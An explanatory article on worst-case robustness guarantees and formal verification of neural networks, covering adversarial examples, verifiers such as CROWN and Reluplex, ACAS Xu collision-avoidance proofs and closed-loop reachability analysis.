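# Worst-case guarantees and approximate robustness for neural networks in autonomous navigation and medical imaging

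## What a worst-case guarantee claims and what tests and statistics claim

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. In a car, a network can identify the colour of a traffic light or choose a steering angle from a camera picture. In a hospital, it can produce a diagnosis or outline an organ from a scan. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs kept out of training. Test accuracy doesn't measure how the network behaves on inputs that differ slightly from those in the test set. A network is robust if it gives the same answer, or nearly the same, when its input changes slightly.

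Image classifiers with high test accuracy can lack robustness almost entirely. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that the network reports as green once a single pixel is turned green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial. For a medical example, suppose a network labels a photograph of a mole benign. Someone then shifts the brightness of every pixel by two or three levels out of 255, some up and some down, and the network labels the result malignant, although a dermatologist would see the same mole in both pictures.

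A program that searches for such inputs is called an attack. A common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how each pixel affects the network's error and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. It repeats this for a set number of steps, and whenever the image differs from the original by more than the tester allows, it brings the image back within that limit.

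### Perturbation sets and specifications

Any proof about small changes needs a definition of "small". Treat a greyscale picture as a list of *d* numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1 (a colour picture has three numbers per pixel). Call the original picture *x* and the altered one *x′*. Two ways of measuring the distance between them dominate the field:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

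A perturbation set is the stated set of changed inputs that a robustness claim covers. In most research it is a ball *B(x, r)*, which contains all inputs within distance *r* of *x*. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Experiments on small colour pictures often use an L-infinity ball with *r* = 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so this ball lets every pixel's brightness rise or fall by up to eight levels.

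What a guarantee covers depends on the distance it uses. In an L-infinity ball of radius *r*, every pixel may change by *r* at once, so a 512 by 512 picture can change by an L2 distance of up to 512*r*. An L2 ball of radius 1 around the same picture contains an L-infinity ball of radius only 1/512, which is about half of one brightness level. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this and warn that a guarantee in one distance can leave ample room for an attacker who uses another. For example, the altered traffic light differs in only one pixel, but that pixel may change by almost the full brightness range. A proof over the 8/255 ball would not rule that out.

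A specification is the precise statement that a proof must establish. Write *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the network's score for class *i*; the network answers with the class that scores highest. For a picture *x* whose true label is *y*, the specification of local robustness is

$$\forall x' \in B(x,r):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = y$$

In words: for every picture in the ball, the highest-scoring class is *y*. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, restate this as a search for a minimum. Take the margin by which the true class beats its closest rival, and find the smallest value that this margin reaches anywhere in the ball:

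$$m(x)=\min_{x'\in B(x,r)}\ \min_{j\neq y}\ \bigl[f_y(x')-f_j(x')\bigr]$$

The specification holds if *m(x)* is above zero. This turns a claim about infinitely many pictures into a claim about one number. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for a network or find an input that violates it. Most verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin *m(x)*. The certified radius is the distance from the input within which a proof guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

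A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class. Its specification pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. For example, it might require the steering angle to stay within two degrees of a given value for every picture in the set.

The specification is local, meaning that it applies only to one picture and its neighbourhood. A developer who proves it for a thousand test pictures has a thousand separate guarantees, which don't cover new pictures that fall outside those neighbourhoods.

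### Four claims that go by the name of robustness

Developers call a network robust on the strength of four different claims. They differ in what they cover and in where chance enters.

| Claim | What it covers | Where chance enters | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack we tried succeeded | The altered inputs that those attacks visited | Only in the attacks' own random choices, if any | Empirical robustness |
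| Failures are rarer than *p* when inputs come from *D* | Inputs met in use, weighted by how often they occur | In the draw of the input | Statistical assurance |
| A random perturbation from this set is harmless with probability 1 − *ε* | All of the perturbation set except a share *ε* | In the draw of the perturbation | Probabilistic robustness |
| Every perturbation in this set is harmless | The whole perturbation set | Nowhere | Worst-case guarantee, or certificate |

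Empirical robustness depends on the attacks used to measure it. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one network design by many methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. One method added random noise to the training pictures and gave extra weight to the most damaging draws. The resulting network classified 41.79% of the test pictures correctly against ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 33.45% against twenty steps, and to 0.0% against a different attack, devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

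Statistical assurance needs a distribution *D*, a description of the inputs the system will receive and how often it will receive each kind. Reliability engineering usually states its claims this way. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists failures per hour for equipment that runs continuously, failures per demand for equipment that waits for a signal, and fatalities per mile for automated cars. Such claims are useful because they bear directly on harm in operation. They hold only while *D* matches the actual operating conditions, so a failure rate measured in a dry summer gives little assurance about the first week of snow.

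Probabilistic robustness keeps the picture fixed and varies the noise. For a picture *x* with label *y*, it is the probability

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,r)=\Pr_{\delta}\bigl[f(x+\delta)\ \text{gives the label } y\bigr]$$

where *δ* is a random perturbation of size at most *r*. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from 100 random draws per picture, too few to tell a failure share of one in a thousand from zero. The kind of noise matters as well as its size. At a radius of 0.08, their conventionally trained network kept its label on 76.19% of draws of uniform noise, where every value in the range is equally likely, but on only 61.88% of draws of Gaussian noise.

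A worst-case guarantee doesn't require a probability distribution. It holds for every perturbation in the specified set, however the perturbation is chosen.

Some certificates come with a chance of error. Li and colleagues define a probabilistic verifier as one that withholds its certificate from a vulnerable input with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This probability is taken over the verifier's own random draws. A 99.9% certificate still covers every perturbation in the set, but up to one run in a thousand on a vulnerable input may wrongly produce a certificate. Randomized smoothing, which certifies classifiers by adding noise, gives guarantees of this kind. In conformal inference, which sets error limits from a sample of past cases, the probability is instead taken over which cases happened to enter the sample. "99.9% robust" could therefore mean several incompatible things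 unless the reader knows what the probability is taken over.

### Bounds from above and from below

The true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the local robustness specification holds. Computing it exactly is rarely possible for networks of practical size, but attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower bound.

If an attack using one perturbation set breaks 30 of 100 test pictures, counting any that the network gets wrong unaltered, then at most 70 are robust, because the attacker can show an input that violates the specification for each of the 30. If a verifier proves the specification for 45 pictures, and the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false specification as proved, then at least 45 are robust. The remaining 25 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 70%. The lower figure is the certified accuracy, the share of test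 inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has a proof.

An undecided picture may be vulnerable in a way the attack missed, or it may be robust but the verifier's bound on the margin was too loose to prove it. A better attack can lower the 70% figure, and a tighter verifier can raise the 45% figure. Two developers could test the same network and correctly publish different results, one 70% and the other 45%.

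A complete verifier would settle all 25, given enough time. But Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers run faster but leave more pictures undecided, and how many depends partly on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues observe that most incomplete verifiers certify little about networks trained only to withstand attacks, even though complete verifiers have confirmed high robustness in such networks when they were small enough to check. A wide gap between the two figures can therefore reflect the weakness of the proof method more than any weakness of the network.

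### Why random sampling misses the worst case

Random sampling also gives an upper bound, since a single harmful draw disproves the specification. But it is a very poor way to search for harmful inputs.

Suppose a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get one score, *s(x)* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* + *b*, and its answer flips when the score crosses zero. The weights all have the same size *a*, but some are positive and some are negative. The input is a 512 by 512 greyscale image, so it has *d* = 262,144 pixels. The perturbation set is the L-infinity ball of radius *r*.

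The most harmful perturbation moves every pixel by the full *r* in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. Each pixel shifts the score by *ar* in the same direction, so the total shift is *dar*.

Random noise moves each pixel by an independent amount, uniform between −*r* and *r*. The variance of one such amount is *r*²/3. The contributions now have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Their variances add up to *da*²*r*²/3, so the standard deviation of the total shift is *ar*√(*d*/3). Dividing the worst shift by this typical one gives

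$$\frac{d\,a\,r}{a\,r\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}=\sqrt{786{,}432}\approx 890$$

The worst-case shift is about 890 standard deviations from the mean shift under random perturbations. Even a hundredth of it is almost nine standard deviations away, and a random draw lands that far in the harmful direction about four times in 10<sup>19</sup>. At a billion draws a second, a tester would wait about 85 years for one.

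If the picture is 100 standard deviations from the point where the label flips, no feasible amount of sampling will produce a failure, and the probabilistic robustness is effectively 1. But an attacker needs only about 11% of the permitted change to flip the label, which is less than one brightness level per pixel when *r* = 8/255.

The gap is largest when all the weights are the same size. To work out how it depends on the weights, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, compared the radius at which a small share of random draws flips the answer with the distance to the nearest flip. For L-infinity perturbations, the ratio is of the order of Σ|*w<sub>i</sub>*| divided by the square root of Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*². If the network uses only one pixel, this quantity is 1 and sampling finds the failure quickly. If the weights point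 in a random direction, it is about 0.8√*d*, only a fifth below the √*d* for equal weights. The gap also widens with the size of the input. In a 2,500-dimensional example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise.

Deep networks are not linear, but the boundaries between their answers are nearly flat around real pictures, which is enough for the result to carry over. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a gap of order √*d* in L2 distance between random noise and the worst case for boundaries with little curvature. The factor is about 400 for the networks they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also studied an attacker who can search only *m* randomly chosen directions out of *d*, where the predicted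 distance is √(*d*/*m*) times the worst case. With one direction in a hundred available, the predicted factor is ten, and the averages they measured on two ImageNet networks were within 4% of that. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions is therefore still far more dangerous than noise.

Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show the same gap in a setting closer to practice. The figures for random noise count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the noise was added, so they can exceed its accuracy on unaltered pictures. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

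| Training method | Correct on unaltered pictures | Label kept under random uniform noise, radius 8/255 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (on pictures altered by PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Training with random noise improved probabilistic robustness but did not change performance under attack. Adversarial training improved both but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 percentage points. Its 46.34% accuracy was measured under attack, so it is also only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

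### Arguments over worst-case bounds

The argument for worst-case bounds starts from the fact that attackers adapt. Cullen and colleagues describe how adversarial training countered the early single-step attacks, researchers responded with multi-step attacks, and defensive distillation countered those until it too was defeated. An attacker needs to find only one attack that the defender has not blocked. A proof over a perturbation set holds against every attack within that set, including attacks not yet invented.

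Rare failures are a second reason, even without an attacker. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that probabilistic guarantees may miss low-probability events and rest on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. If a network misreads one picture in ten million, a test on 100,000 pictures has a 99% chance of showing no such error. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would take ten million in about four days of continuous driving. Whether one misread picture matters depends on the rest of the car, but where it could kill someone, a test of that size gives little evidence that the network is safe.

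The workshop report points out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice because of a fault in their shared software. Cars that run identical networks will tend to make the same mistake at a confusing junction, where human drivers would make different ones. An attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can also use it against every car in the fleet. An average failure rate per car doesn't show whether failures happen together.

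One objection to these guarantees is that the set of perturbations they cover may omit the real hazards. The usual set, a norm ball, contains the faint speckle that an attack computes. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts such balls with the perturbations that cameras meet in practice, which come from rain, fog and man-made changes to the scene. Cullen and colleagues add rotations and shifts. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a trivial change to the eye but a large one in L-infinity distance, because a dark pixel replaces a bright one at every sharp edge. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research (2018)* questions whether norm balls describe attackers either. It finds a lack of concrete security scenarios that require small norm-bounded changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can take the sign down. The paper also reports that the best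 defences against small norm-bounded changes seem not to carry over to other threats.

The other main objection is that most failures do not involve an attacker. Zhao argues that in benign surroundings it is enough to keep the share of harmful perturbations below an acceptable threshold, and often unnecessary to require that it be zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls adversarial training overly conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. There is evidence that ordinary disturbances do little damage. Franceschi and colleagues found that they could reduce most ImageNet pictures to about three bits, a visibly crude rendering, without changing the label a deep network assigned. The 11-point loss in accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, was on unaltered pictures. A hospital that faced a similar loss on its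 scans and had no attacker to fear would lose more than it gained from adversarial training.

This objection applies most strongly to training for the worst case. Running a verifier on a finished network takes computing time but doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. However, verifiers can prove little about networks that had no robust training, so it is hard to get a useful guarantee without also losing some accuracy. Participants in the Pennsylvania workshop also worried that exaggerated worst cases would produce systems so cautious that they became less safe. A car that brakes hard for every conceivable obstacle is a likely example.

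Even a valid certificate over a well-chosen set does not show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so its predictions are perfectly stable but mostly wrong. An adversarial example can also be certified if it lies far enough inside the wrong class's decision region. Certified accuracy counts a certified prediction only if it is correct, which testers can check in the laboratory because they know the true labels. On the road or in the clinic, the true label isn't known in advance, so the certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

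Zhao describes safety as a property of the system, not of a component. A car that misreads a traffic light may still avoid harm if it has a second sensor. But certifying every image may not be enough to keep a car without a second sensor on the road, because each steering command changes the next image, and small errors that meet the specification on each image can add up.

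## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about small networks

Aircraft collision avoidance also has the problem that commands affect later inputs, and its networks are small enough for exact proofs. Large commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The next generation of this system is ACAS X, which has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu advises only on horizontal turns, so the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) either keeps its course or turns to avoid another aircraft (the intruder).

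Engineers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a concern because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. As an experiment, engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, and together these take up less than three megabytes. The networks are an early prototype, but they became one of the most popular test cases for verifiers.

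### The networks and their properties

The system works from seven quantities. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers rounded to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Five times nine makes 45 networks. The other five quantities are the inputs to whichever network is in use:

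- the distance between the aircraft
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's own heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Unlike an image classifier, the system selects the output with the lowest score.

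Each network has 300 units in six layers of 50. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications, called properties, for these networks. Under Property 3, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft at high speed. Under Property 8, the network must output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the intruder is behind the ownship and flying the same way, the vertical separation is large, and the previous advisory was "weak left".

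Each perturbation set is a box that gives a range for each of the five inputs. These boxes can be far larger than the small balls around single images that robustness claims usually cover. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, covers the network's full design range of distances, directions and speeds.

### Bounding the output

A verifier can't try every point in a box, so it computes with whole ranges at once. A network with one input and two units is enough to show how:

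$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

The output is the absolute value of *x*, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose the specification says that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, layer by layer. Here *x* lies between −1 and 1, and so does −*x*. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound *y* ≤ 2 is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because it allows for both ReLUs being 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

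Linear relaxation keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same *x*. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* below zero and *u* above it, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1 it is (*z* + 1)/2. Putting it in place of both units gives

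$$y\ \le\ \frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1$$

The *x* cancels, and the bound is exact. CROWN, which many current verifiers build on, does this for whole networks. To bound an output from above, it works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper line where the unit's weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over a box is easy to compute.

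Linear relaxation is not always exact. For example, *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) is zero for every *x*, but the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second give *y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − *αx*. If *α* is 0 or 1, this proves only that *y* ≤ 1. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically, but even the best choice here, *α* = ½, proves only that *y* ≤ ½.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem. Both units return their input when *x* is at least 0, so *y* = *x* − *x* = 0, and both return zero when *x* is at most 0, so *y* is again 0. The same split proves that *y* is at most 1 in the first example, since *y* equals *x* on one half and −*x* on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

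A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a unit, creating one branch where the unit's input is positive and another where it is negative. It then computes new bounds for each branch. If the bounds prove the specification, the verifier is finished with that branch. If it finds an input that violates the specification, it stops the search. Otherwise it splits the branch again. Once the splits have fixed the state of every unit, the network is linear on that branch and standard methods give an exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete, given enough time. In the worst case, 300 units produce 2<sup>300</sup> branches, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

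### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues used a different method to reach exact answers. Their program, Reluplex, is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that meet a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. Here the conditions describe the network, the box of inputs and the negation of the property. Any values that meet all of them are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the property holds.

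Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear conditions. Simplex starts from a trial assignment and repairs broken conditions one at a time. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and temporarily allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two-unit network by asking whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives a *y* between 0.5 and 1.

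1. All variables start at zero. That is too low for *y*, so Reluplex raises *y* to 0.5.
2. Since *y* is the sum of the two units' outputs, Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU condition. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input equals *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5 and the second unit's input becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, as it should be, and every condition holds.

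The search ended without any splits. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the new bounds to settle the rest. They gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best of these solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

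Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and the rounding errors could make its proofs unsound. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew, but they state that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Why exact verification is hard

Complete verification requires deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

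To prove this, Katz and colleagues translate a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not *c*" becomes 1 − *c*. A single unit can then evaluate a clause with terms *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>:

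$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, so the clauses can all be satisfied together exactly when some input makes the total *n*.

The translation also has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. Two more units per input can do it, with the condition

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\tfrac12-x\bigr)=\tfrac12$$

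The left side is the distance from *x* to ½, so only 0 and 1 qualify. (The construction that Katz and colleagues published for this step also allows values in the middle, but the theorem still holds if this equation replaces it.) A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so it doesn't determine how long it takes to verify a particular one. In practice, the time depends heavily on how many units the bounds leave undecided, and that number grows with the perturbation set. Katz and colleagues measured the effect at one input point of an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex proved local robustness within an L-infinity distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds. At 0.05 the proof took 1,331 seconds, and at 0.1 it took 14,560 seconds (about four hours), roughly 2,400 times as long as at 0.01.

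### From days to two minutes

Katz and colleagues' results for five of the ten properties show how widely the cost varied in 2017.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 2.7 hours per proof on average |
| 3. An intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 minutes per proof on average |
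| 6. An intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network tested | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slower intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers judged these networks acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to do so even when the intruder is far away. Engineers therefore have to judge whether a counterexample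 reveals a fault in the network or in the specification.

The same ten properties are now a benchmark in an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that checking them originally took from seconds to days. The 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds per instance. The benchmark has 186 instances, because it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools settled every instance within the limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 42 instances. Faster hardware explains part of the gain, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

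Another entry, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It runs an attack and then tries linear relaxation, without splitting the problem through branch and bound. It proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold, which shows how much these proofs depend on splitting.

These networks are also easier to verify than image networks because they have only five inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 32 smaller boxes, and a few rounds of halving make the boxes small enough for tight bounds. Halving the range of every pixel in a 512 by 512 image would produce 2<sup>262,144</sup> boxes.

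### Safe advisories, unsafe encounters

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of a network. ACAS Xu is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter, which is a closed-loop property because each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the next input.

A network can satisfy Property 3 without preventing a near mid-air collision. The property's box requires the ownship to fly at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They approach each other nearly head-on at 1,940 feet per second or faster, so they cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. In that time even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision includes a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in the box ends in one, whatever the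 network outputs. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder at the same altitude is 250 to 400 feet away, which is already within the 500-foot limit. Proofs of these properties show that the networks give a sensible output where the sensible choice is obvious, but not that the aircraft stay out of such positions.

Earlier in an encounter, individually sensible advisories can still form a bad sequence. Suppose a network always advises a turn when an intruder is ahead, as property 3 requires, but switches between left and right every second. Each advisory satisfies the property, but the aircraft weaves along its original line towards the intruder.

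Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop is safe under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. A worst-case guarantee here always depends on an assumption about how the intruder flies, because no advisory system could protect the ownship from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it.

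Their method first rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The rounded system has finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can simply run the networks on them and needs no bounds on ReLUs. In effect, the networks that replaced a lookup table become one again. The analysis then runs backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets. With a coarse grid there are about 1.27 million.
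2. For each set and each possible advisory, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only those earlier positions in which the network really would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the positions that remain. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If the search reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

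A path to a near mid-air collision in the rounded system might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks. If the original system stayed safe, they refined the grid and searched again. On the coarse grid, the search usually took less than a minute to find a path that also ended in a near mid-air collision on the original networks.

In one encounter, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow ownship. The system immediately advises a turn, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. They are more worried by a second encounter, in which the intruder approaches from behind and the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong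 right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the angle that encodes its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause.

An earlier evaluation simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000, but it couldn't show whether the errors or the advice caused those collisions. Bak and Tran ran simulations under the ideal assumptions, with starting positions and speeds drawn uniformly from the full range. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million runs produced 17 near mid-air collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such test campaigns would have found no collisions. Even 150 million of these runs produced no collision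 with the ownship flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, as in the chase from behind. A regulator might reasonably accept such a system if it prevents many more collisions than it causes. Unlike the comparison of collision counts, the backward search reveals which encounters the system makes worse.

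Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for a narrower range of speeds, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. The proof took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It applies only to the system with rounding built in, because the original networks could give a different advisory between grid points. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to fly the rounded version, which Bak and Tran expect to perform slightly worse. They also found a collision in the original system with the ownship flying between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, just below the range the proof covers.

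### Later closed-loop proofs

Most other closed-loop tools work forwards. They start from a set of possible states, bound the network's outputs over that set, compute a reachable set containing every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeat from there. Because each step overestimates the possible states, the set can grow until it overlaps the unsafe region even though no real path leads there. Tools have analysed the ACAS Xu networks this way but, according to Bak and Tran, only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

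*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of the field through twelve shared benchmarks. One of them, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises on climbing and descending. It has nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 units. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it. The specification requires the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds, for every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the advice. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, checked two simpler versions, each with a fixed rule for the pilot's choice.

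| Rate of descent at the start | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the acceleration that leads closest to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

Each answer took about a fifth of a second or less. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on the pilot as well as the network. At 25.5 feet per second, the violation is not the network's fault, because the benchmark limits acceleration to a third of gravity, and an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and immediately pulls up that hard is still only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later. The violations are not collisions, since the aircraft remain at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. The proofs cover only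 a four-foot band of starting heights and single values for the rate of descent. A pilot who varied the acceleration from second to second might also receive advice that differs from the advice in the proof.

CORA's other results show what makes closed-loop proofs easy or hard. In a spacecraft docking task, the simulations looked stable, but the reachable set grew so fast over the 40 seconds that CORA could not reach a conclusion. In a task where a robot steers around an obstacle, robust training, which uses whole sets of states, made the proof about 180 times as fast. CORA verified a conventionally trained network in 412 seconds and a robustly trained one in just over two.

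The benchmark closest to road traffic is adaptive cruise control, in which a network sets a car's acceleration. CORA proved in about three seconds that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to slow down. The network receives the distance and the speeds as exact numbers. If the car had to estimate them from a camera picture, the proof would also have to cover the estimation errors.

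## Steering from camera images: taxiing aircraft and a simulated car

A verifier can prove something about a network that steers from camera images only after someone defines the set of images the proof should cover. For ACAS Xu, engineers could give a range for each of five numbers. A comparable property for a driving camera would cover every image that shows a car five metres ahead. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use this example to explain why nobody can write down such a set. "A car five metres ahead" has no precise mathematical meaning because the image also depends on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else in view.

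A norm ball around one picture is precise, but it describes changes of weather and light badly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a white lane marking might fall from 0.8 to 0.2 at night, so an L-infinity ball that contains the night picture needs a radius of at least 0.6. Any ball with a radius of 0.5 or more also contains a uniformly mid-grey picture, because no pixel can be more than 0.5 from mid-grey. That grey picture is therefore in both the ball around a left-hand bend and the ball around a right-hand bend. A network gives it only one steering angle, which is wrong for at least one of the bends, so no network could meet the specification. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) make the general point in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a ball large enough to hold a night picture also holds pictures that no camera can form.

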